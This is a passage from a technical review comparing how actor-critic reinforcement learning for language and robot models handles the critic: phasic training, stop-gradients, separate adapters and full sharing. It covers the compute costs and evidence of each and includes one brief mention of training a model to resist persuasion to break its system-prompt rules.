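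*Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) keeps the buffer the same size by doubling the number of iterations per phase whenever each policy iteration collects half as many states. Cutting the number of parallel games from 256 to 1 therefore raised the iterations per phase from 32 to 8,192. With the learning rate and other settings also adjusted, the average normalized return differed by only 0.052 between the largest and smallest batches. A developer adapting PPG to a language model should therefore choose the amount and variety of buffered data first, rather than copying 32 iterations per phase.

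### One network instead of two

The second network roughly doubles PPG's training time and parameter count. Cobbe and colleagues also tested a single-network version, in which one value head supplies the advantages and trains the features. In the policy phase, a stop-gradient prevents the value loss from changing the shared layers. In the auxiliary phase, the value gradient flows through the whole network while the KL term constrains the policy.

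This version performed almost as well as the original and took about as long to train as PPO. Cobbe and colleagues had worried that the value head would learn poorly during the policy phase, when it could not change the features it used, but this was not a major problem. They attribute this to the full value gradient in the auxiliary phase.

*ADAPT*, by contrast, keeps its stop-gradient permanently. Training the same language model both ways would test whether value gradients improve its features. The permanently detached head should get the same number of extra passes over the buffer, since otherwise the phasic model could perform better just because its critic had more training. Researchers would also need to compare the two critics' accuracy.

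### Delaying the critic

*Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* proposes Delayed-Critic Policy Gradient (DCPG), in which the policy and critic share one network but the critic learns only in the auxiliary phase. During the policy phase, PPO trains the policy while a penalty, $\tfrac12(V_\theta(s) - V_{\text{old}}(s))^2$, limits changes to the value predictions. During the auxiliary phase, the value head trains on the buffer while a KL term limits changes to the policy. The advantages therefore come from a critic that lags behind the policy.

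The delay is meant to reduce memorization. The researchers measured the cosine between value gradients at different states, which shows whether learning the value of one state helps with another. In PPG, this cosine fell in most games as the number of training levels rose from 1 to 200. DCPG had a higher cosine than PPG in 12 of the 16 games. A low cosine is only indirect evidence of memorization, since more varied levels may also require more varied updates.

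Two more direct restraints on the critic, a lower discount factor and a penalty on large value predictions, also each raised PPG's scores by about 10 points, but the predictions then levelled off too early. DCPG's critic underestimated values early in training, but in most games its predictions later reached the true values.

The researchers also tested a hybrid, Separate DCPG, which gets its advantage estimates from a separate critic trained as in PPG. Scores are averaged over 10 runs per game and scaled so that PPO scores 100.

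| Method | Source of advantages | Value head on the policy's backbone | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPG | Separate critic | Learns the separate critic's targets | 136.7 | 160.3 |
| Separate DCPG | Separate critic | Learns its own delayed targets | 147.5 | 174.4 |
| DCPG | Shared, delayed critic | Learns its own delayed targets | 148.9 | 184.5 |

PPG's auxiliary head also trains only in the auxiliary phase, so the timing of value training does not explain Separate DCPG's 14-point gain on new levels. Unlike PPG, Separate DCPG trains its shared value head on targets based on that head's own older predictions, and uses a penalty to keep the head's predictions steady while the policy learns. Replacing the separate critic with the delayed one added another 10 points, so the separate critic's more aggressive training did not produce more useful advantages. Compared with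 PPG, DCPG raised the return on new levels from 16.4 to 23.1 in BigFish but lowered it from 7.7 to 6.3 in CaveFlyer.

A delayed critic would be most relevant for a language model when training repeats a small set of prompts. The delay would matter more at lower values of $\lambda$ in GAE, where the policy gradient depends more on the critic's out-of-date predictions.

### Related methods for larger pretrained models

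*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) is the use of PPG closest to language model training. The paper fine-tuned a 220-million-parameter transformer with PPG after the model had learned to play Minecraft by imitating people in online videos. It attached the value heads to the last transformer block and initialized the main one to zero, because random initialization could cause destructive updates early in training.

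VPT describes its policy phase as normal PPO that uses each sample once, so the value gradient apparently reached the shared transformer in that phase too. The experiments show that PPG can train a large pretrained network. They compared different starting models and penalties but did not compare PPG with PPO, so they don't show whether the phases helped.

VPT's experiments also illustrate a limit of PPG's KL term. VPT added a second penalty for drifting from the original pretrained policy. Without it, the agent learned to collect only the four items the pretrained model could already obtain, even at the best of five learning rates. The researchers think the agent forgot other skills before they could earn any reward. PPG's KL term cannot prevent such gradual forgetting because its reference policy resets at every auxiliary phase. The policy gradient alone could have caused the forgetting,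 so this result is not evidence that the value loss did damage.

*Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) uses a partly phasic method to train Qwen2.5 language models to decide when to use tools. The value head shares the policy's backbone. A warm-up phase trains only the critic, with the backbone's learning rate set to one-tenth of the value head's. Both losses then train the model together. Without the warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points lower on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark.

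Kumar, Wu and Suley explain that without the warm-up, random early critic gradients would corrupt the backbone. But the warm-up also reduced the critic's average calibration error from 0.238 to 0.043, so better advantage estimates could account for some or all of the gain.

Other systems use either phased training or shared features, but not both. *AdCoEvo* (2026), an advertising system, trains the value model before the policy in each round, but keeps the two models separate. If an update moves the policy by a KL divergence of more than 0.01, the system restores the earlier weights. The same check could set a hard limit on how far an auxiliary phase can move the policy.

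*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses one language model as both the policy and a critic that writes out its reasoning. It replaced alternating updates with batches that mix the two tasks, and the shared model performed better in the paper's ablations. Because the critic generates text instead of regressing on returns through a value head, this result is weak evidence about whether phasic training would reduce interference from a value head.

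### What PPG would cost for a language model

*CLaaS* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B using PPO with a shared backbone, in batches of 32 responses of up to 8,192 tokens each. With these settings, a buffer of 32 batches would hold 1,024 responses and at most 8.4 million response tokens, which is four times the number of states in PPG's buffer. But tokens in one response share a prompt and usually a final reward, so the number of different prompts and responses is a better guide to diversity than the number of tokens.

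The text itself would take about 40 megabytes, even with prompts of 2,048 tokens. Storing the old policy's outputs for the KL term takes much more space, because a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The estimates below assume a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and 2 bytes per number.

| Way to recover the old policy's outputs | Storage | Drawback |
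|---|---|---|
| Save every token probability | 2.5 terabytes | Impractical size |
| Save the final hidden states | 69 gigabytes | Also needs a copy of the old policy head |
| Save the 20 most likely tokens | 1 gigabyte | Does not constrain the other tokens individually |
| Save the old weights and recompute | 16 gigabytes, or about 0.2 for a LoRA adapter | An extra forward pass each time |

For a game with 15 possible actions, by comparison, the probabilities for PPG's whole buffer would need only about 63 megabytes.

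Reinforcement learning code for language models often estimates KL divergence from the sampled tokens alone, which needs almost no storage. But in PPG, the buffered tokens come from a series of earlier policies, while the KL term compares the current policy with the one at the start of the auxiliary phase. The estimate would need a correction for that mismatch, and the correction would add noise.

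The auxiliary passes would also add computation. In the next table, a forward pass over one response counts as 1 unit and a backward pass as 2. A separate critic gets one forward and one backward pass per response, as in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). All designs include one policy pass, and the PPG rows also include one forward pass to record the old policy's outputs.

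| Design | Backbones in training | Units per response |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, shared backbone | 1 | 3 |
| PPO, separate critic | 2 | 6 |
| Single-network PPG, one auxiliary pass | 1 | 7 |
| Single-network PPG, six auxiliary passes | 1 | 22 |
| Two-network PPG, six auxiliary passes | 2 | 43 |

These figures leave out the computation needed to generate and score the responses, so total training time would rise by a smaller factor. Even so, single-network PPG with six auxiliary passes would need almost four times as much training computation as PPO with a separate critic. With one auxiliary pass, the two would need about the same amount, and the results in *PPG Reloaded* suggest that fewer passes might be enough.

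Single-network PPG would save memory by avoiding a separate critic. Fully training a separate 8-billion-parameter critic takes about 128 gigabytes, assuming 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimizer state. But if the policy and critic are small adapters on one frozen base model, a separate critic adds little memory. PPG would then be worth its extra computation only if value features improved the policy.

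## Blocking or separating the critic's gradient in a shared language model

Phasic training uses extra computation so that value gradients can enter the backbone without changing the policy's outputs much. A developer who doubts that a pretrained model needs those gradients can block them throughout training. The value head then takes the policy's hidden states as input, but its loss never updates the backbone. The single-network version of Phasic Policy Gradient also blocks these gradients, but only during its policy phases.

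Blocking the gradient uses almost no extra memory and prevents the value loss from damaging the backbone. The main objection is that the critic must then rely on features that were not trained to predict reward. If those features omit something that affects the return, the critic's estimates will be wrong, and the errors will reach the policy through the advantages. The severity of this problem depends on how much information a language model's hidden states already contain about its chance of success.

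### How a stop-gradient works

A stop-gradient, written $\text{sg}$, returns its input unchanged in the forward pass and has a derivative of zero in the backward pass:

$$\text{sg}(h) = h, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \text{sg}(h)}{\partial h} = 0.$$

The value head, with weights $\psi$, predicts $v = f_\psi(\text{sg}(h))$. Its own gradient is the usual one, because the path from the loss to $\psi$ does not cross the stop-gradient. The path from the value loss to the backbone's weights $\theta$ runs through $h$, so the chain rule multiplies that gradient by zero. The combined loss then gives $\theta$ exactly the policy gradient. In code, the change is one call:

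```
h      = backbone(tokens)               # one forward pass for both heads
logits = policy_head(h)
value  = value_head(detach(h))          # same numbers, no path back

loss = policy_loss(logits, advantages) + c * mean((value - returns)^2)
loss.backward()

clip_gradient(backbone, policy_head)    # separate limits
clip_gradient(value_head)
optimizer.step()
```

The advantages and returns are constants here, computed before the update. Applying `detach` to `value` instead of `h` would stop the value head from learning as well. One can check the placement by running the backward pass on the value loss alone and confirming that every backbone gradient is zero.

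Even with a stop-gradient, a large critic gradient can still shrink the policy's step if the two share a clipping limit, so the code clips the two groups separately. The value coefficient $c$ matters much less with a stop-gradient, because it scales only the value head's gradient and Adam largely cancels a constant scale. The head's learning rate matters more, and a developer can raise it without changing the backbone's.

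### Two language-model systems that block the gradient

*ADAPT*, the system that steers a simulated robot through dark warehouses, runs on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. At each step, the policy chooses whether the robot moves forward, turns left, turns right or stops. The policy and value heads both read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its answer. The policy head keeps only the scores of the four action words and adds a small trainable correction that starts at zero, so reinforcement learning begins from exactly the policy that supervised training produced. The value head passes the same hidden state through a normalization layer and a small network.

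The value head, unlike the policy, also receives the fraction of the 100-step limit that remains. The same sound and depth readings can be worth much less at step 95 than at step 5, and the hidden state may not encode which step it is. The developers knew the features lacked this information and supplied it directly. Letting the value gradient into the backbone could not have recovered it, because it was missing from the input.

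The developers wanted to avoid a second backbone and to keep the critic's objective from "dominating or distorting policy-relevant representations". As further precautions, they trained the critic first while the policy stayed frozen, clipped each group of weights separately, and gave the value head a learning rate 100 times that of the backbone's adapters.

The finished system reached its target in 90.6% of episodes in unfamiliar warehouses with clean audio, and in 60.0% with noise from nearby machinery. Reinforcement learning contributed only part of this performance. In familiar warehouses with machinery noise, it raised the success rate from 62.9% to 67.4%. The ablations varied the audio adapter, the reward and the policy's memory of past actions, but not the path of the critic's gradient. *ADAPT* therefore shows that a system with a detached critic can work, but does not test its claim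 that detaching the critic is better.

*How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stop-gradient for agents that act over many turns. Its method, FACTOR, trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), a simulated shopping site (WebShop) and simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld). The main training signal is the outcome at the end of an episode, so FACTOR uses a critic to estimate how much each action contributed. The critic is a two-layer value head, 1,024 units wide, that takes the policy's last hidden state just before each action as input. Each hidden state has 3,584 numbers, so the head has about 3.7 million parameters, roughly 0.05% of the model's total.

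FACTOR trains the head on Monte Carlo targets, which are outcomes the policy obtained rather than the critic's own predictions. After an episode, it restores the environment at one or two intermediate points and runs the policy four times from each, for up to 15 more turns. This produces about 850 new targets per training step, and the head also trains on those from the previous nine steps. Each action's credit is its reward plus the change in predicted value. The predictions are computed from a slowly moving average of the head's weights. When the credits are summed over an episode, the intermediate values cancel, and Ma and colleagues fix the first and last values so that the sum always equals the episode's advantage. An inaccurate head can therefore give credit to the wrong action without changing the total.

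The blocked head learned useful values. After 50 training steps, its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with observed returns on ALFWorld, 0.87 on WebShop and 0.83 on ScienceWorld. The credits had the same sign as a more heavily sampled estimate for 84.2% of the actions tested, rising from 76.8% early in this period to 89.2% late. Wang and colleagues' separate critics for mathematics did far worse, correctly predicting the direction of change in value about half the time, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Progress in a household simulator is often explicit in the text ("You pick up the apple"), while a wrong step in a proof can look correct.

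Replacing the head's credits with the plain episode return lowered success from 92.5% to 91.5% on ALFWorld and from 49.3% to 47.9% on ScienceWorld, in a single training run for each. The extra episodes needed for the targets increased environment interactions 3.5-fold and training time by 25%.

FACTOR normally trains its head for ten steps before using the credits. Using them immediately lowered performance by 1.1 points on ALFWorld and 1.5 on ScienceWorld, again in single runs. No value gradient could reach the backbone in either case, so the gain from warming up cannot come from protecting the backbone. This strengthens the case that better advantages also explain part of the warm-up gain that Kumar, Wu and Suley reported for a shared backbone.

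Ma and colleagues describe the stop-gradient as an implementation detail and do not argue for it. They never trained a version in which the value gradient flowed into the language model, and neither did *ADAPT*.

### The same choice in small transformers

Kachaev and colleagues did make that comparison, in the TD3 experiments where gradient norms exploded when both losses updated a shared transformer. Their networks were far smaller than a language model. The transformer had one layer, was 128 units wide and took the last ten observations from a simulated robot as input. The paper's list of arrangements appears to swap the names of the blocked and unblocked versions, but its figures and discussion both show that only the unblocked one failed. They also replaced the transformer with an ordinary feedforward network and found similar instability when the actor and critic both updated one shared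 layer, so attention is not the cause.

The result is also evidence against the main objection to blocking, that critics generally need their own gradient to learn adequate features. Any such need should have been obvious here, because the features started out random and only the actor's updates shaped them. Yet the blocked critic supported a policy about as good as one with a separate critic. However, TD3 trains its actor by following the gradient of the critic's predicted value, so the actor's updates may favour features that help predict value. PPO's policy gradient is less likely to do this.

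The collapse is weaker evidence about language models. TD3 trains on replayed data and uses its critic's own predictions as targets. The learning rate was also high, at $3 \times 10^{-4}$, which is 30 times the rate for the backbone's adapters in *ADAPT* and 600 times FACTOR's. Returns in these robot tasks can reach the hundreds or thousands, whereas the reward for a language model's answer often lies between 0 and 1, and larger prediction errors produce larger value gradients. These differences all make a runaway gradient more likely in the robot experiments. Kachaev and colleagues tested sharing only with TD3, and their PPO agents failed to learn the standard robot tasks at all. Their experiments show that unblocked sharing can fail completely, but not that it would when PPO fine-tunes a pretrained model.

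### Separate adapters on one frozen base

A stop-gradient prevents the critic from building any features of its own below the value head. Adapters remove that restriction without requiring a second full-size model. For each adapted weight matrix $W$ in the frozen base, the policy and the critic use

$$W_\pi = W + B_\pi A_\pi, \qquad W_V = W + B_V A_V,$$

where each product $BA$ is a low-rank correction. The value loss can change $A_V$ and $B_V$ but not the policy's pair. The critic gets its own hidden states in every layer.

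Santacroce and colleagues compared this design, which they call Hydra-PPO, with a joined version in which the policy and critic share one adapter. GPT-4 judged the responses of five models against one another on four datasets for Llama 7B and two for OPT 1.3B. The table gives average win rates, along with memory use and speed for the Llama model.

| Model | Win rate, Llama 7B | Win rate, OPT 1.3B | Memory for weights | Seconds per sample |
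|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised model | 48.6% | 49.1% | – | – |
| PPO from that model, adapters on four bases | 50.7% | 56.6% | 53.2 GB | 18.75 |
| Supervised model with a reward head | 48.5% | 43.5% | – | – |
| Hydra-PPO, separate adapters | 55.5% | 52.3% | 15.9 GB | 6.47 |
| Hydra-PPO, joined adapter | 46.5% | 47.5% | 14.3 GB | 5.01 |

The last two rows are the relevant comparison, because both versions started from the supervised model with a reward head. For Llama, PPO with separate adapters raised the win rate by 7 points, while PPO with a joined adapter lowered it by 2. For OPT, separate adapters raised it by about 9 points and a joined adapter by about 4. Joining the adapters saved 1.6 gigabytes of weights and 23% of the time per sample, which doesn't justify a win rate 9 points lower on Llama. Part of the large speed advantage over four bases comes from batching, since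 the smaller models left room for four samples per GPU instead of one. The speeds of the separate and joined versions also converged at 1,024 tokens, where generating text took most of the time.

The gap varied widely between datasets. On Llama, separate adapters were ahead by 18 points on summaries of Reddit posts and by 15 on StackExchange questions, but by only 4 on general instructions. The joined version was about a point ahead on a collection of assistant dialogues.

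Interference from the value loss is a plausible explanation for these results, but the experiment does not isolate it. The joined model used one rank-128 adapter for both the policy and the critic, while the separate version used two, so the joined model also had half the trainable capacity. It was also highly unstable, and Santacroce and colleagues needed several attempts to find workable settings. On StackExchange, the joined model learned to repeat its answers, but so did the model with adapters on four separate bases, in which the policy and critic shared nothing. Repetition is therefore not a reliable sign of interference. The experiment did not include a joined adapter with a detached value head, which would have separated the effect of the value gradient from that of the critic's reduced freedom.

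Their supervised stage provides contrary evidence. There they trained a single network to imitate good answers and to predict which answers people prefer, with the second loss weighted at 0.1 or less. Adding this loss did not change Llama's average win rate but lowered OPT's by almost 6 points, which Santacroce and colleagues suggest could be due to the smaller model's limited capacity. A 7-billion-parameter backbone can therefore also be trained to predict reward without visible harm when the training data are fixed, but in PPO the critic's targets change with the policy.

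### How much value information the hidden states contain

The cost of blocking has an exact form. Whatever a value head computes from the hidden state $h$, its expected squared error against the return $R$ is at least

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(R \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(V(s) \mid h)\big],$$

where $s$ is the full text so far. The first term is chance, which limits every critic. The second is the error that remains when texts with different values have the same hidden state. Suppose two unfinished solutions, equally common, have success rates of 0.9 and 0.3 but produce the same $h$. The best prediction for both is 0.6. Chance accounts for a squared error of 0.15, and the shared hidden state adds 0.09. A value gradient could remove the 0.09 by pushing the two hidden states apart.

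Two different texts rarely produce exactly the same hidden state in a large transformer, so the practical limit on a critic whose gradient is blocked is how much a small head can extract from that state. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* tests this with POISE, a method whose critic is a linear regression on the policy's hidden states that passes no gradient into the policy.

POISE averages the hidden states from one middle layer over the last few tokens of the prompt, and separately over the last few tokens of the model's reasoning. It adds three measures of how uncertain the model was about its next tokens. For Qwen3-4B this gives 5,123 numbers, all from a forward pass that training needs anyway. The regression uses these numbers to predict the prompt's value, meaning the policy's average success rate on that prompt.

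Reading the finished response creates a problem that an ordinary value head does not have. Suppose the regression could tell from a response whether its answer was right. It would predict 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing. POISE therefore samples two responses to each prompt and uses each one to predict the baseline for the other:

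$$A_1 = R_1 - g(\phi_2), \qquad A_2 = R_2 - g(\phi_1).$$

Here $\phi_i$ denotes the features from response $i$ and $g$ is the regression. The two responses are independent given the prompt, so the baseline does not bias the policy gradient. The regression is likewise trained to predict the reward of one response from the features of the other.

Before using POISE for training, the researchers compared the regression with a separately trained critic as large as the policy. They used four models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to GPT-OSS-120B, on mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following. The regression was competitive with the critic and often more accurate. However, its inputs included an attempted answer and the model's uncertainty, which the critic did not receive in this comparison. A laboured attempt is a good sign that a problem is hard, so the result does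 not show that a linear readout beats a trained network when both have the same information.

Other tests suggest that the information is easy to find. The regression worked on most layers, and averaging over more or fewer tokens made little difference. Small neural networks' predictions correlated no better with true success rates than the linear regression's did. Response length alone predicted value much less well, so the regression was not just learning that long answers tend to fail.

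Policy training keeps changing the backbone features that the regression reads, which could have made the regression less accurate. POISE refits it at every step on recent responses, and its accuracy stayed stable throughout training in checks every 40 steps.

The researchers then trained two models on six kinds of reasoning task, with the same compute budget for each method. The table gives average scores on 17 benchmarks.

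| Method | Responses per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO, which uses the other response's reward as the baseline | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO, a refinement of GRPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

RLOO is the better comparison for judging the value estimates, because it differs from POISE only in the baseline. Predicting the value instead of using a single noisy reward added 1.7 points for Qwen and 1.6 for OLMo. DAPO also differs in how it divides its sampling budget. For a batch of $B$ responses with $m$ responses per prompt, the covariance of the policy gradient is

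$$\frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{within}} + \frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}},$$

where the two matrices measure variation within and between prompts. Going from two responses per prompt to eight quadruples the second term. POISE's lead over DAPO therefore reflects more varied prompts as well as its critic.

A smaller experiment on mathematics compared POISE with PPO that used a separate, full-size, token-level critic. From a starting score of 25.8, POISE reached 50.1 and PPO reached 49.3. The 0.8 gap could easily be chance, but the blocked linear critic did at least about as well as a second 4-billion-parameter model. A version of POISE that read only the prompt scored 47.5. A version that used each response to predict its own baseline scored 40.7, so the bias described above lowers scores substantially in practice.

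This is good evidence that a blocked critic can learn useful values for whole prompts. POISE gives every token in a response the same baseline, and its developers leave token-level values to future work. Token-level values are harder to learn, and separate critics also learn them poorly, so if a detached head's predictions were nearly flat within a response, the stop-gradient would not necessarily be the cause.

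Some evidence suggests that hidden states also track value within a response. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* cites work by Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou that traced this information to a small set of neurons. Some of these neurons predict the value of the current state, while others track the change in value from one reasoning step to the next, which is what an advantage is meant to estimate. So far, researchers have used these neurons only during generation, not to train models.

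## The case for full sharing, and why the comparisons disagree

Blocking the critic's gradient protects the policy's backbone, but it also stops the backbone from learning from reward prediction. Full sharing keeps that training signal and needs no second model or extra training phase.

The best evidence that the value signal is useful comes from small game-playing networks. Cobbe and colleagues found sharing critical for PPO on Procgen, and Xiao and colleagues found that policy and value gradients agreed on average in their Atari networks. A pretrained language model probably has less to gain from value features, so the main reasons to share its backbone are that sharing takes little extra memory and compute and that there is evidence the value loss need not do much harm.

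The best-known early success of sharing is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind described in 2017. Its predecessors used one network to propose moves and another to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network with two heads, and DeepMind found that it played better than separate networks, although it was slightly worse at predicting professional players' moves. Its policy head learned to imitate the moves that a search had selected, and the search used the value head during play. Better value estimates therefore improved its play directly, which can't happen with a language model when the developer discards the critic after training.

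### A shared critic in a 7-billion-parameter robot policy

The most relevant experiment in favour of sharing comes from robotics. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train OpenVLA, a model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs robot commands. Most of OpenVLA is the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Each command is a few tokens, each selecting one of 256 settings for one part of the movement, so the policy is still a next-token predictor. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a named object and put it on a plate. Success earned a reward of 1, and grasping and holding the right object earned 0.1.

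The policy and critic shared the whole transformer. Training updated rank-32 adapters in every linear layer and all the weights of a three-layer value head. Liu and colleagues also trained a version in which the critic had its own transformer. That version earned comparable reward, but training was 35% slower and used 81.3 gigabytes of GPU memory instead of 44.4.

They ran each design with only two random seeds. If individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the difference between two-seed averages has a standard error of 3 points, so a real gap of 4 or 5 points could easily go unnoticed. The result rules out a collapse like the one Kachaev and colleagues saw in their shared transformer. But the shared model did not do better, so there is no sign that the value gradient helped the policy.

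The paper doesn't say whether the value gradient reached the adapters. It mentions no stop-gradient, and without one the gradient would flow into them. If the code did block it, the experiment would be evidence for a detached critic instead. The paper also doesn't say how the separate critic was initialized.

The position from which the value head read its hidden state made a visible difference. Reading it at the first action token gave the highest and most stable returns. Reading the last action token, or all of them joined together, was worse. Liu and colleagues don't explain why, but one possible reason is that later positions have already processed part of the chosen action. A critic at those positions predicts something closer to $Q(s,a)$ than to $V(s)$. If it learned $Q$ perfectly, the expected one-step error would be

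$$\mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s', a') \mid s, a\big] - Q(s, a) = 0,$$

and the advantages would contain nothing but noise. POISE pairs responses to avoid a similar problem. A badly placed value head could therefore make a shared critic look harmful even if its gradient did no damage.

The shared model also kept its ability to follow instructions. After reinforcement learning, it completed 93.8% of the training tasks, and 89.1% when the instructions were worded in unfamiliar ways. A model trained only on demonstrations completed 78.1% and 67.2%. In *Wiring Matters*, by contrast, an extra head's gradient weakened a robot model's understanding of instructions. Liu and colleagues did not report these tests for the separate critic, so sharing could still have weakened instruction following to a lesser degree.

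### What sharing saves

In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) derived formulas for the compute used in each stage of training. The table applies them to models of equal size, counting a forward pass over one response as 1 unit and a backward pass as 2.

| Stage | Separate critic | Shared backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the response | Policy only | Same |
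| Scoring the response | 3 units (reference, reward model, critic) | 3 units (reference, reward model, shared model) |
| One training pass | 6 units | 3 units |
| Numbers stored per backbone parameter in full training | 8 | 4 |

Sharing cuts the work after generation from 9 units to 6. It doesn't reduce the work of scoring, because the shared model still has to process the finished response to predict its values. The last row includes each weight, its gradient and the two running averages that Adam keeps for it. Using a separate critic doubles this total.

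Sharing usually reduces elapsed time by less than it reduces computation. The policy generates its responses one token at a time, and sharing doesn't speed that up. If the policy and a separate critic train at the same time on different GPUs, sharing mostly saves hardware. In robot training, simulation also takes time, which may partly explain why a whole extra transformer slowed the OpenVLA experiment by only 35%.

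Adapters reduce memory use because only the adapters and the heads need gradients and optimizer state. At 16-bit precision, a second copy of 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes. The separate OpenVLA critic added 37 gigabytes, so most of the increase was probably intermediate results stored for backpropagation. Two adapters on one frozen base would avoid the second copy of the weights, and running their passes one after the other would avoid storing both sets of intermediate results at once. Much of full sharing's memory advantage would then disappear, though the critic would still need its own passes through the network.

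Besta and colleagues also attribute the drawback of sharing to optimization, because one backbone has to follow a single training schedule for two losses with different scales and curvature. They recommend sharing mainly when memory is scarce or when a separate critic would be about as large as the policy.

### Later systems with shared critics

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) adopted the OpenVLA design in *RLinf-VLA*. They chose a shared critic because a separate one would take a lot of computing resources and complicate GPU allocation. On 25 simulated pick-and-place tasks, PPO with the shared critic raised OpenVLA's success rate from 53.9% to 96.1%, while GRPO, which has no critic, reached 84.4%. For OpenVLA-OFT, a variant that outputs several movements at a time, PPO raised the rate from 28.1% to 97.7% and GRPO reached 94.1%. A shared critic was therefore better than no critic on these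 tasks, but the main experiments did not include a separate critic, so it is unknown whether one would have done better still.

Papers can call a policy and critic "shared" even when the critic's loss cannot change the policy. *π_RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for two robot models, π0 and π0.5, each of which joins a vision-language model to a 300-million-parameter action network. During reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues froze the vision-language model and trained only the action network. The value head of π0.5 takes its input from the frozen model, so its loss cannot change the policy's trained weights. The value head of π0 takes its input from the action network, so its loss can change the policy unless the code blocks it. Average success on the simulated manipulation tasks in LIBERO rose from 77.1% to 97.9% for π0.5 and from 57.6% to 96.1% for π0, but only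 the π0 result could be evidence for full sharing. *ADAPT* also describes its critic as "backbone-shared", but the critic shares only the forward pass.

Chen and colleagues also tried moving π0's value head from the action network to the frozen vision-language model. Value predictions became more accurate and the success rate rose slightly, even though the head no longer received the robot's own physical state. They attribute the gain to the change in input, because the action network processes noisy, half-finished actions. But the move also stopped the value gradient from reaching the action network's weights, which could explain some of the improvement.

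On the pick-and-place benchmark ManiSkill, both models got worse at first and then improved. Chen and colleagues attribute the early drop to inaccurate advantages from the new critic. Interference can't have caused the drop in π0.5, because its policy and critic shared no trained weights. An early drop in performance is therefore not a reliable sign that value gradients have damaged a backbone, the danger that led Stiennon and colleagues to use separate networks.

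*CLaaS*, a recent system, trains Qwen3-8B to keep following the rules in its system prompt while another model tries to talk it into breaking them. The value head shares the policy's backbone and learning rate, and training updates a rank-32 adapter. The table gives averages over nine runs. "Forgetting" is how many percentage points performance on earlier scenarios fell after further training.

| Method | Critic | Final success rate | Forgetting |
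|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 27.2% | – |
| REINFORCE++ | None | 43.9% | 8.3 |
| PPO | Shared | 49.0% | 5.4 |
| SDPO, which learns from written feedback | None | 75.2% | 4.2 |

PPO forgot less than REINFORCE++, though one would expect it to forget more if value gradients were seriously damaging the backbone. But PPO also had twice the learning rate and a different correction for old data, so the critic may not be the reason it forgot less. *CLaaS* did not test a separate critic and does not specify whether the value gradient reached the adapter.

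### The main comparisons side by side

Seven comparisons varied the amount of sharing between policy and critic, and they reached different results.

| Comparison | Model | Pretrained | Weights trained | Data | Critic's starting point | Runs | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Text summarizer | Yes | All | On-policy | Reward model (main runs) | Not stated | Separate |
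| Santacroce and colleagues | Llama 7B, OPT 1.3B | Yes | Adapters, rank 128 when shared | On-policy | Supervised model with a reward head | – | Separate adapters |
| Liu and colleagues | OpenVLA, 7B | Yes | Adapters, rank 32 | On-policy | Not stated | 2 | About equal |
| Cobbe and colleagues | Game network | No | All | On-policy | Random | 3 per game | Shared |
| Nafi and colleagues | Game network | No | All | On-policy | Random | 5 per game | Early layers shared |
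| Garcin and colleagues | Game network | No | All | On-policy | Random | – | Separate |
| Kachaev and colleagues | One-layer transformer | No | All | Off-policy | Random | – | Separate, or shared with a blocked gradient |

On-policy training uses responses from the current or a very recent policy, while off-policy training also reuses much older data. No other column explains the last column by itself.

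### Which explanations have support

Pretraining could explain the disagreement. A pretrained network already has useful features, so a value loss has less to add and more to damage. But Cobbe and colleagues and Garcin and colleagues trained networks from scratch on Procgen and reached opposite conclusions, so something else must matter too. Among the pretrained models, two comparisons favour separation and one is a tie. Nobody appears to have compared both designs in the same architecture with and without pretraining, so the role of pretraining is still a guess.

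Adapters might protect a shared policy by limiting how the value loss can change it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-32 adapter has about 262,000 trainable parameters, or 1.6% of the full matrix. This limit could explain why sharing worked in OpenVLA. However, Santacroce and colleagues' shared model also used an adapter and was highly unstable. Its rank was four times as high, but no one has shown that lowering the rank would fix the instability. Liu and colleagues found that training was slightly more efficient at lower ranks, but they don't report whether the same was true with a separate critic.

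Old data may explain the collapse in Kachaev and colleagues' experiments, and it can cause a collapse even without a critic. In *CLaaS*, REINFORCE++ improved when it could reuse responses for up to 25 updates but collapsed when the limit was 50. PPO with a shared critic trained successfully with a limit of 25. Kachaev and colleagues' critic also learned from its own predictions, unlike PPO's critic in *CLaaS*, and no experiment has separated the effect of this difference from the effect of old data.

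There is better experimental evidence that the critic's starting point matters. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trained an image generator with PPO and found that briefly training the critic before the policy began to change improved the final result, with all other settings the same. FACTOR, the method for multi-turn agents, also benefited from a critic warm-up, even though a stop-gradient protected its backbone. These experiments show that better initial value estimates can improve a policy without reducing interference. Stiennon and colleagues' separate critic began as a copy of the reward model in their main runs, which may explain part of its advantage, but they did not test the effect of that starting point on its own.

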